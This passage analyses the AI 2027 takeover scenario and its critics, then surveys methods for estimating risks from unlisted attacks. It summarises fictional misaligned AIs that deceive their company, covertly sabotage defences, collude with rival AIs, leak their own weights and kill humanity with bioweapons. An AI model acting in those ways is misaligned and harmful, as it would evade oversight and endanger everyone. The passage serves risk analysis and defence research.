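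In the ending that Buterin discusses, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI is working against it, but keeps using the AI because a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only months behind. Later versions win the American government's trust and come to run much of the economy. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange for a single system called Consensus-1 to replace them and secretly serve the goals of both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons silently infect almost everyone before Consensus-1 triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

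Buterin mainly objects that in AI 2027, the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's stay roughly the same. He does not argue about whether AI will advance as fast as the scenario describes or turn out misaligned. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and a world with such medicine should also have far better protection against disease. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

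Kokotajlo sees no contradiction. He imagined the leading companies absorbing or crushing their rivals during 2028, so that misaligned AIs develop nearly all the new technology. In that scenario, the second-strongest AI isn't on people's side either.

### The disease arithmetic

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is with R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually run from 12 to 18. An outbreak dies out when each case causes, on average, fewer than one new case.

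Buterin gives rough guesses of how much three measures would cut transmission. Cleaner air, from filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, would cut it by a factor of 4. Rapid tests that let infected people isolate themselves would cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune defences of the nose, throat and lungs by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, which would bring measles with an R0 of 18 down to one new case per case.

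He puts the overall reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times and says this would stop even measles from spreading. A twentyfold reduction would, but after a tenfold reduction each measles case would still cause between 1.2 and 1.8 new ones.

The next table shows how much the result depends on Buterin's assumptions. Every row except the last starts from a disease with an R0 of 18.

| Situation | Transmission falls by a factor of | New cases per case |
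|---|---|---|
| All three measures work everywhere | 18 | 1.0 |
| Each measure has 80 per cent coverage | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| The tests miss the new pathogen | 6 | 3.0 |
| All three work, but R0 is 36 | 18 | 2.0 |

With 80 per cent coverage, cleaner air leaves 40 per cent of transmission (0.2 + 0.8/4) instead of 25 per cent. The other two measures become less effective in the same way, so a fairly small gap in adoption more than halves the combined benefit.

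Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures work independently, but they might overlap. If people who know they are infected stay at home, a larger share of the remaining infections will happen there, where filters in offices and schools can't prevent them.

Most tests, like PCR, find only known pathogens, so Buterin also wants devices that continuously read the genetic sequences in the environment and flag new ones. He thinks they would make it very hard for a pathogen to spread worldwide undetected, even if the attacker released several that were dangerous only in combination. But somebody would still have to recognise that an unfamiliar sequence was a threat.

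Measures that fail to stop a disease can still slow it down. If each case causes 18 more, one infection could grow to more than eight billion in 8 rounds of transmission, assuming there are always new people to infect. If defensive measures cut the 18 to 3, it would take 21 rounds. With 12 days per round, defenders would have about eight months instead of three to find a treatment.

An attacker could rely less on contagion by infecting many people directly. Suppose it infects a million people and the measures hold transmission at 0.9 new cases per case. The total is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the original number, or ten million cases. That would be a disaster, but most of humanity would not be infected.

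These calculations cover only the airborne route. Buterin acknowledges that his biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), but he thinks these threats could not produce the sudden, complete victory in the scenario.

Defenders have reasons to install such measures whatever they think of superintelligence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private names the same fear, a pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. They worry that AI will help a human attacker before detection and prevention are ready. Cleaner air would also help protect people against that kind of attack.

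### Three preconditions

Filters do not help if the attacker can switch them off. Buterin therefore names three preconditions for his defences to work:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 cannot immediately hack every country's or city's defences.
3. Consensus-1 does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

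He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier or develop some of their security locally.

Buterin expects defenders against hacking to have the advantage in the long run, because developers with good AI tools could find the bugs in critical software before releasing it. The AI-written security proofs of 2026 give this some support, though they covered only limited properties. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person, could not produce secure code, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as it is in the AI 2027 scenario. This is a good reply to the claim that secure software is impossible, but in the scenario those copies work for the attacker, which has no reason to secure other people's computers.

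He wants people to have loyal AI on their own devices that warns them when someone or something is trying to manipulate them. This AI could be somewhat weaker than the persuader, because the persuader would face a person and an AI together. Universal adoption might take too long, so he would settle at first for protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions. Kokotajlo replies that in this ending nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone until it is too late. DeepCent's AIs might be strong enough to expose OpenBrain's, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust them.

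Kokotajlo accepts that the three preconditions might be enough to prevent a knockout blow, but denies that they would be enough to win the war that followed. Even if France's power grid and networks resisted every hack, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the combined industries of the United States and China.

### Objections about unimagined attacks

Some of the critics' objections to Buterin would still stand if defenders had a complete list of the AI's possible attacks, while others would not.

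Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised one objection of each kind in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. One was that whatever method a misaligned superintelligence chose would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with". A complete list of methods would largely answer this objection, since defenders could then prepare for the better method too.

Demski's reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An attacker can choose the best of all its plans, including any that people have thought of, so blocking one plan may hardly matter. Suppose the plague has a 90 per cent chance of success and an unlisted plan has 85 per cent. Completely stopping the plague lowers the attacker's best chance by only five percentage points. If the unlisted plan has 95 per cent, stopping the plague makes no difference.

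Broad defences do better than this if they also weaken plans that nobody has listed. Verified software and independent local authorities, for example, would hinder many attacks that don't involve disease. Demski has to assume that some excellent plan avoids nearly all such obstacles, while Buterin has to assume that few plans do. Criticising one imagined plague cannot settle which of them is right.

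Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular strategy if it prepared carefully. But he thinks a six-month gap between the two AIs is probably too big, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the weaker one had missed, or find a way to sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

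Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might advance, thinks a six-month delay for defenders would be fine. Installing physical infrastructure takes years, and a takeover might too. If the attacker needs two years to build its factories and robots, a defender six months behind still has 18 months to respond.

The reply is convincing where both sides have to build things, but less so where the attacker needs only a better idea. In the scenario, AI research runs at about 50 times its normal speed by late 2027. At that speed, a six-month lead equals 25 years of ordinary progress. An attacker with that lead could develop a weapon that needs much less construction than the defenders expected.

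### Objections about who controls the best AIs

Demski's other objection would hold even if defenders could list every possible attack. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and people would rely on those AIs to develop their defences. The coalition could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor version. Viliam, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, imagines an AI that designs a deadly virus and a filter that stops every virus except that one.

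Davidson doubts that the AI could hold back good defences without being detected. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. An excellent idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence of sabotage, and the staff could then retrain the AI. The test works only for ideas that the experts can think of, so it would be weakest where the AI's advantage was greatest. Davidson also thinks the company would be unlikely to make this much effort.

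Kokotajlo answers with a comparison to OpenAI. Many people want it to adopt stronger safeguards against concentrated power, and experts could easily list ten good ones. If OpenAI adopted different ones, people would disagree about whether that was suspicious, and nothing would happen. Similarly, he expects OpenBrain's AI to run impressive defensive projects in public but leave out those that would stop it. When Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, replies that pressure from nearly everyone would have a substantial effect, Kokotajlo concedes that a company united in distrusting its AI would be in a different position, since he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and a few worried employees.

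More companies would not necessarily solve the problem. Demski points out that even thousands of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs might share the same faults. Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against people and share the gains. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't side with people and report the others. He argues that people could offer it a reward backed by courts and laws, whereas its fellow plotters would be known liars. Finnveden replies that people probably would not offer enough, and might not be able to tell which AI was telling the truth.

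Buterin grants much of this. He writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so he wants AI abilities spread among many countries and companies. The two sides mostly disagree about how likely it is that some strong AI will work for the defenders.

Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, raises another objection, which doesn't depend on unimagined attacks or misaligned AIs. He asks why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions brought on by AI. If defence naturally kept up, he suggests, such an AI should have existed beforehand. A single example cannot show that defences always arrive late, but Buterin's disease arithmetic allows little delay in adopting them.

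### Whether a partial failure would deter an attack

Buterin argues that his defences could work without defeating every attack, because a high chance of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI that already held a powerful position. The survivors might recover and fight back, as the victims of many surprise attacks have done.

How well this works depends on what the AI expects if it stays peaceful. Suppose it values total victory at 1, failure at 0 and peace at h. It should attack only if its chance of victory is greater than h. An AI that expected to get 60 per cent of what it wanted by waiting would need a better than 60 per cent chance of victory to justify attacking. One that expected people to shut it down next week would have almost nothing to lose, and might attack with even a 5 per cent chance.

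A later scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation includes deterrence of this kind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written in early 2026, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors that start only a month behind. OpenBrain's misaligned AI secretly allies with its Chinese counterpart, as Finnveden feared. But one competitor's AI is on people's side, and the plotters put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, so they settle for a deal that leaves people the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

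The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of what real AIs would do, but it does show that people who worry a great deal about takeover find it plausible that close competition would help. It also shows how much could still be lost, since the AIs gain three-quarters of space by threatening an attack that would probably fail. The scenario's author adds that a misaligned AI could concentrate on whichever domain most favours attackers. Buterin has argued elsewhere that strong defences in one domain can make up for weak ones in another, but good software security would not stop a plague after its release.

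### Later rounds in 2026

Both sides have since focused more on who controls AI and how fast it develops. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway for delaying superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a wish list rather than another prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview in which Kokotajlo discusses how the United States and China could agree to slow AI down.

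Buterin also favours more time. In his 2025 essay he suggested a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, and Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines would leave more room for defences. According to RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026), Buterin said in July 2026 that he was open to a slowdown or pause if circumstances justified one, but he feared proposals that would leave control with a few governments or large companies. He also wanted people to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a severe economic crisis, that would show whether AI had become too dangerous.

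In November the argument moved to a proposal that Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, calls plan C. In Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), AI companies that care about safety would race to widen their lead, pause just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, make one AI as safe as they could, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin replies that the plan amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build the dangerous technology first.

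If Plan C worked, Demski's objection about unimagined attacks would matter less, because people would have the strongest AI on their side. But if the chosen AI were misaligned, nobody else would be close enough in capability to resist it. Buterin had already warned in 2025 that a single dominant AI could remove the countermeasures people would need against it, and Kokotajlo agreed that there were alternatives to building one.

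EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists Buterin's alternatives as open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Open access could help defenders keep up, but it could also spread a misaligned AI. In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain's AI leaks its own weights onto the Internet, and more than a dozen governments start using it because they fear falling behind.

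## Putting a probability on attacks nobody has thought of

Buterin and his critics disagree about how many excellent attack plans are missing from the defenders' list. A government deciding how much to spend on air filters, secure software and spare generators can't wait for them to agree, so it needs at least a rough probability that an unlisted attack will succeed. Philosophers and statisticians have studied this kind of estimate for decades, though mostly for scientific theories.

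### The catch-all hypothesis

The probabilities of a set of competing hypotheses add up to 1 only if the set leaves nothing out. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony suggested completing the set with a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. A doctor's catch-all is that the symptoms come from a disease not on her list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* explains that when researchers discover a new disease, it gets its own place on the list, and the catch-all covers whatever remains.

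Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give an example in which the catch-all matters a great deal. A food inspector orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1 per cent of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20 per cent in a careless one. All five tests are positive. If she had thought the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, she should now be almost certain this one is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive.

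Suppose she had given contaminated strips a probability of 1 per cent beforehand. Five positive results have a probability of 0.2^5, or 0.00032, if the kitchen is careless, and 1 if the strips are contaminated. By Bayes' theorem, the strips are now about 98 per cent likely to be contaminated. She was nearly certain about the kitchen only because she had left this unlikely explanation out.

She could do this calculation because she had identified the explanation. The statistician George Barnard described the problem with unidentified explanations in a 1962 discussion, reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Leonard Savage had argued that anyone can complete a list of explanations by adding "something else", whose probability is usually "definitely very small". Barnard asked how likely a penny is to come up heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can say, because no prediction follows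 from "something else". When Dennis Lindley called its probability ε, the usual symbol for a tiny quantity, Barnard replied that ε "may be anything up to 1".

Defenders have the same difficulty when nothing seems to be happening. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a known kind of attack is under way, and that such an attack has a 90 per cent chance of setting off an alarm within six months. After six months without an alarm, the chance that the attack is under way falls to about 1 per cent. Nobody knows how likely an unlisted attack is to set off an alarm, so defenders can't work out how much six quiet months should lower their estimate that one is under way.

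Shimony chose not to give the catch-all a number. Lindley preferred to state every probability on the condition that the list of hypotheses is complete, and to add new ones when somebody thinks of them. Both positions are consistent, but a government can't use either to decide how much to spend. The condition is also easy to forget. Another participant, Egon Pearson, suggested that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional and "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

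The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to think that the catch-all is often large. According to *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025), he argues from the history of science that today's scientists are probably missing theories that later ones will consider fundamental. This is a reason to doubt that any list is complete, but it doesn't give a probability for the next ten years, and a new theory may not lead to a new weapon. Military history is more reassuring, because most of the famous surprise attacks had been listed by someone beforehand and dismissed by others.

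### Revising the list

Theories of growing awareness deal with what to do when a new possibility turns up. Suppose a company's security team thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its next breach will come from a deceptive e-mail, a 30 per cent chance that it will come from a dishonest employee, and a 10 per cent chance that it will come from something else. The team then learns that attackers can get in through the building's cooling system.

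The philosopher John Earman described a method he called "shaving off", in which the new possibility takes its probability entirely from the catch-all. If the cooling system gets 4 points, the probabilities become 60, 30, 4 and 6. Earman was dissatisfied with it, partly because each discovery leaves less probability for later ones.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a more flexible rule, which lets the probabilities of the old possibilities change but keeps the ratios between them. The team could lower the probability of the e-mail to 50 per cent and that of the employee to 25, give the cooling system 20, and leave 5 for something else. The e-mail would still be twice as likely as the employee. Wenmackers and Romeijn use a similar rule for scientific hypotheses.

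The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reply that no such rule holds in every case, because a new possibility may change the relative probabilities of the old ones. For example, a museum may think thieves are three times as likely to come through a door as through the roof, since the walls are hard to climb. If a guard then points out that thieves could hire a crane, the museum should change that ratio.

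None of these proposals shows how large the remaining catch-all should be. A discovery removes one possibility from the catch-all, but it may also be a sign of many more. The weaknesses that AI models found in existing encryption in 2026 are probably a sign of more, because those models are likely to keep improving.

### The car that would not start

Experiments suggest that people assign too little probability to possibilities missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. The failure was a car not starting. The full version of the tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems".

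*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which college students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start. They estimated how many of the delays came from each branch of a tree of possible causes. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw a version with three of the six main branches removed. Everyone was told that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

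The 93 students who saw the full tree gave 7.8 per cent to "all other problems". If the students who saw a shortened tree had allowed fully for the missing branches, their figure would have been 7.8 per cent plus those branches' shares. The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected |
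|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The two groups of students moved only 16 and 28 per cent of the missing probability to "all other problems", and the mechanics moved 41 per cent. They assigned the rest to the branches they could see. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a starting failure of any kind to be less likely, so an incomplete list can make the whole system look safer.

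The groups were small. The expected shares come from other people's estimates for the full tree, not from records of broken-down cars, so the experiment shows that the judgments were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. Naming many separate causes may make people overestimate the total.

Later work supports the main finding. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations and concluded that the broadest problem is availability, meaning that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind. Unclear categories sometimes made the problem worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still underestimated what was missing.

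Engineers have used fault trees to make serious safety decisions. In the 1970s, an American team led by Norman Rasmussen used them in a three-year, $3 million study of reactor meltdowns. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, limited data made the calculations uncertain, but the study's summary presented its very low probabilities so confidently that it hid this uncertainty. A review committee later said it was "certain" that the study had understated its margins of error.

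The forum discussion *conjunction fallacy and probabilistic risk assessment* suggests a related mistake. People assume that a detailed, plausible route to disaster is the likely one. They calculate that it is very improbable and conclude that the design is safe, but a bad design may have many more likely routes that nobody described.

### Allowing for a flawed analysis

A safety analysis can be wrong, and for very small risks this possibility may matter more than the answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the analysis is sound. Then

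P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The analysis itself provides only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if it is sound. Suppose it puts the chance of a breach at 0.1 per cent, there is a 10 per cent chance that it missed a pathway, and a breach is 50 per cent likely if it did. The total is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0509

or about 5.1 per cent. That is 51 times the figure in the analysis, and over 98 per cent of it comes from the missed pathway. Making the listed pathways ten times safer would lower the total only to 5.0 per cent, while halving the chance of a missed pathway would lower it to 2.6 per cent.

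A 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, though many were only rounding or copying mistakes.

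They also divide a sound analysis into an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. If these have probabilities of 99, 95 and 99 per cent, the chance that all three hold is about 93 per cent. Proof-checking software can make the calculations almost certain to be correct, but it doesn't improve the other two probabilities. A missing idea, as in weak uncontainability, is usually a gap in the model, while a missing fact, as in strong uncontainability, is a gap in the theory.

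Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. This is their answer to the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to certainty. Suppose an argument makes takeover 99 per cent likely but has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed. If takeover would be 30 per cent likely given a flaw, the total probability is about 85 per cent.

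The hardest number to choose is P(X | not A), the probability of the event if the argument against it is wrong. Ord and colleagues apply their formula to the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of an error in the argument must be far greater than that, but an error would not make the disaster likely, because no adversary is looking for errors to exploit.

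An attacker does search for flaws. In one of Ord and colleagues' examples, an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, so the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. If an attacker would find and exploit the flaw half the time, it adds one in two thousand, or 500 times as much. The 50 per cent in the breach example is therefore a guess about the attacker's ability, and a stronger attacker would justify a higher figure.

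### Estimating from incidents seen once

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the probability of something new from a record of past events. Alan Turing devised a method for this during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is

number of types seen exactly once / total number of observations

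If a company has recorded 200 security incidents and 12 types of attack appear only once, the estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new type is 12/200, or 6 per cent. This is because 12 of the 200 incidents would each have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

The estimate is useful for a biologist who samples beetles from the same forest in the same way every day, but it works badly for defenders because attackers avoid methods that are blocked. Suppose the company faces 1,000 more attempts, 940 of known types and 60 of new ones. If its defences stop 95 per cent of the known attacks and none of the new ones, 47 known attacks and 60 new ones get through. New types make up 6 per cent of attempts but cause 56 per cent of breaches. If attackers notice the defences and give up on the known types, new ones may cause nearly all the breaches.

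The record also comes from attackers weaker than a superintelligence. A bank would learn little from two hundred burglaries by teenagers about what an expert locksmith might do. And the company can count only the incidents it noticed, so attacks that left no trace are missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills. This figure includes failures from causes the designers never considered, so engineers can use it without listing those causes. We have no comparable record of societies that have faced a misaligned superintelligence.

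Without a relevant record, forecasters must rely on judgment. Toby Ord has estimated the chance that various dangers will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces his table, which lists the chance from unforeseen dangers caused by human activity as 1 in 30, the same as from engineered pandemics. He intends his estimates to give the right order of magnitude, so the figure for unforeseen dangers could be several times higher or lower.

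### The burden of proof

Ball thinks many people who worry about superintelligence don't show what it could do. He says they assume it can do whatever the scenario requires because, "After all, it's superintelligence". He calls this reasoning tautological, though he accepts that most of them are too clever to say outright that it could do anything.

The charge is fair when the argument changes the meaning of "superintelligence." An AI that outthinks the best humans can't necessarily build a nanofactory in a week. Defining superintelligence as an AI that can do anything would guarantee that ability, but someone would then have to show that such an AI could exist. Appeals to unlisted attacks have a similar weakness. One commenter on Barnard's discussion observed that a single counterexample can refute a claim about all cases, but nothing can refute a catch-all. However many attacks defenders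 block, someone can always say there is another one.

But inferring success from strength can be informative. "Deep Blue will beat this beginner" is a real prediction because it rests on past games and could be wrong. Supporters of the argument about superintelligence have no such record to cite. They can point to the gap between present technology and the limits of physics, and to weaknesses that AI models have already found in established defences. This evidence supports a substantial probability of success better than it supports near-certainty. It doesn't have to show that an AI could do everything because, as Ball's critics reply, being better than people may be enough.

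Ball's confidence that a takeover would fail is also a claim about plans he hasn't imagined. He doesn't have to list every plan, because the limits he cites apply to many at once. But Ord's formula applies to his argument as well. If his argument implied a takeover risk of 0.1 per cent, but had a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20 per cent if it were flawed, the total risk would be about 2.1 per cent.

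The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), argues that the greater the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before taking a warning seriously. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers led by Roger Boisjoly warned against launching it in cold weather, NASA dismissed their concerns, and seven astronauts died in January 1986. The engineers could not prove the shuttle would fail, but NASA didn't need proof to justify waiting for a warmer day.

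Price considers the objection that this principle would let anyone forbid anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth handing over your wallet. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer depends on those probabilities being sound, and they rest partly on guesses about attacks nobody has listed.

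How much proof to demand also depends on the proposed measure. If a measure costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £10 billion, it is worth buying when the chance of needing it exceeds one in 10,000. Air filters have a low threshold because they also prevent ordinary illness. A worldwide ban on advanced AI has a much higher threshold because it would give up the technology's benefits and might require force. Ball opposes such a ban but writes that he would support one if he thought an AI could develop full molecular nanotechnology overnight. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree largely about probabilities.

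### What could lower the estimate

A second analysis can greatly reduce the risk from a missed pathway if it is independent of the first. In the breach example, suppose that each of two analyses has a 10 per cent chance of missing a pathway and that defenders fix whatever either one finds. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 1 per cent of the time, and the total risk falls from 5.1 to about 0.6 per cent. If the second analysis misses 80 per cent of what the first missed, the total risk falls only to 4.1 per cent.

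Engineers often wrongly assume that failures are independent. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Two security teams that learned from the same textbooks, or two copies of the same AI model, may likewise miss the same attack.

An unsuccessful search is also evidence, but how much depends on the searcher. Suppose a trusted AI would find a missed pathway 80 per cent of the time if there were one. If it finds nothing, the chance of a missed pathway falls from 10 per cent to

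(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.022

or 2.2 per cent, and the total risk falls to about 1.2 per cent. A weaker searcher that would find it only 20 per cent of the time lowers the total to just 4.2 per cent. Defenders could estimate these detection rates by hiding known weaknesses in a copy of the system. But people would have to design those weaknesses, so the test would say less about attacks beyond human imagination.

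A more useful sign would be several generations of increasingly strong AI models searching the same system and finding fewer and fewer new kinds of attack. This evidence is easiest to get for a small system, such as a cipher or a program that controls a dam. For a whole society, nobody can run the search or check most of the attacks it suggests safely.

Defenders can also reduce the harm from a missed pathway without finding it. If manual controls, backups and limits on what any one system can reach lowered the chance of a breach through that pathway from 50 to 10 per cent, the total risk would fall to about 1.1 per cent.

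### Dividing a budget

General resilience measures, such as manual controls, help against many attacks at once, but they compete for money with defences against named threats. The best way to split the budget depends on the probability assigned to the catch-all, though less than one might expect.

Suppose a city has a 20 per cent chance of a disaster from named attacks and a further chance from unlisted ones. Each £1 million spent on named attacks halves the remaining risk from them. Each £1 million spent on resilience cuts the risk from both kinds by a fifth. The city should spend each million where it removes the most risk:

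| Initial risk from unlisted attacks | Resilience becomes the better purchase from |
|---|---|
| 1% | The sixth million |
| 5% | The fourth million |
| 10% | The third million |
| 20% | The second million |

If the unlisted risk is 5 per cent, the first million removes 10 percentage points of risk when spent on named attacks, but only 5 points (a fifth of 25) when spent on resilience. After three million has been spent on named attacks, the named risk is down to 2.5 per cent and the total risk is 7.5 per cent. A fourth million would remove 1.25 points if spent on named attacks, but 1.5 points (a fifth of 7.5) if spent on resilience.

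A twentyfold difference in the catch-all probability changes the answer by only four million, so a rough estimate may be enough for a city with several million to spend. In every row, the city first spends on defenses against the attacks it can name, then moves to resilience once it has made the cheapest gains. A city that set the catch-all probability to zero would switch too late or not at all, because it would leave the unlisted risk out of the comparison.

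The example assumes that resilience works equally well against all attacks nobody has described. Air filters and backups each help against only some of them, so a city would do better to buy several kinds of resilience than a lot of one.

The example also assumes that blocking a named attack removes its risk. A criminal may give up when blocked, but a determined attacker will try another route, which moves the risk into the catch-all. The city should therefore switch to resilience sooner against a determined attacker, and work on the named threats for longer against ordinary criminals, who reuse familiar methods.
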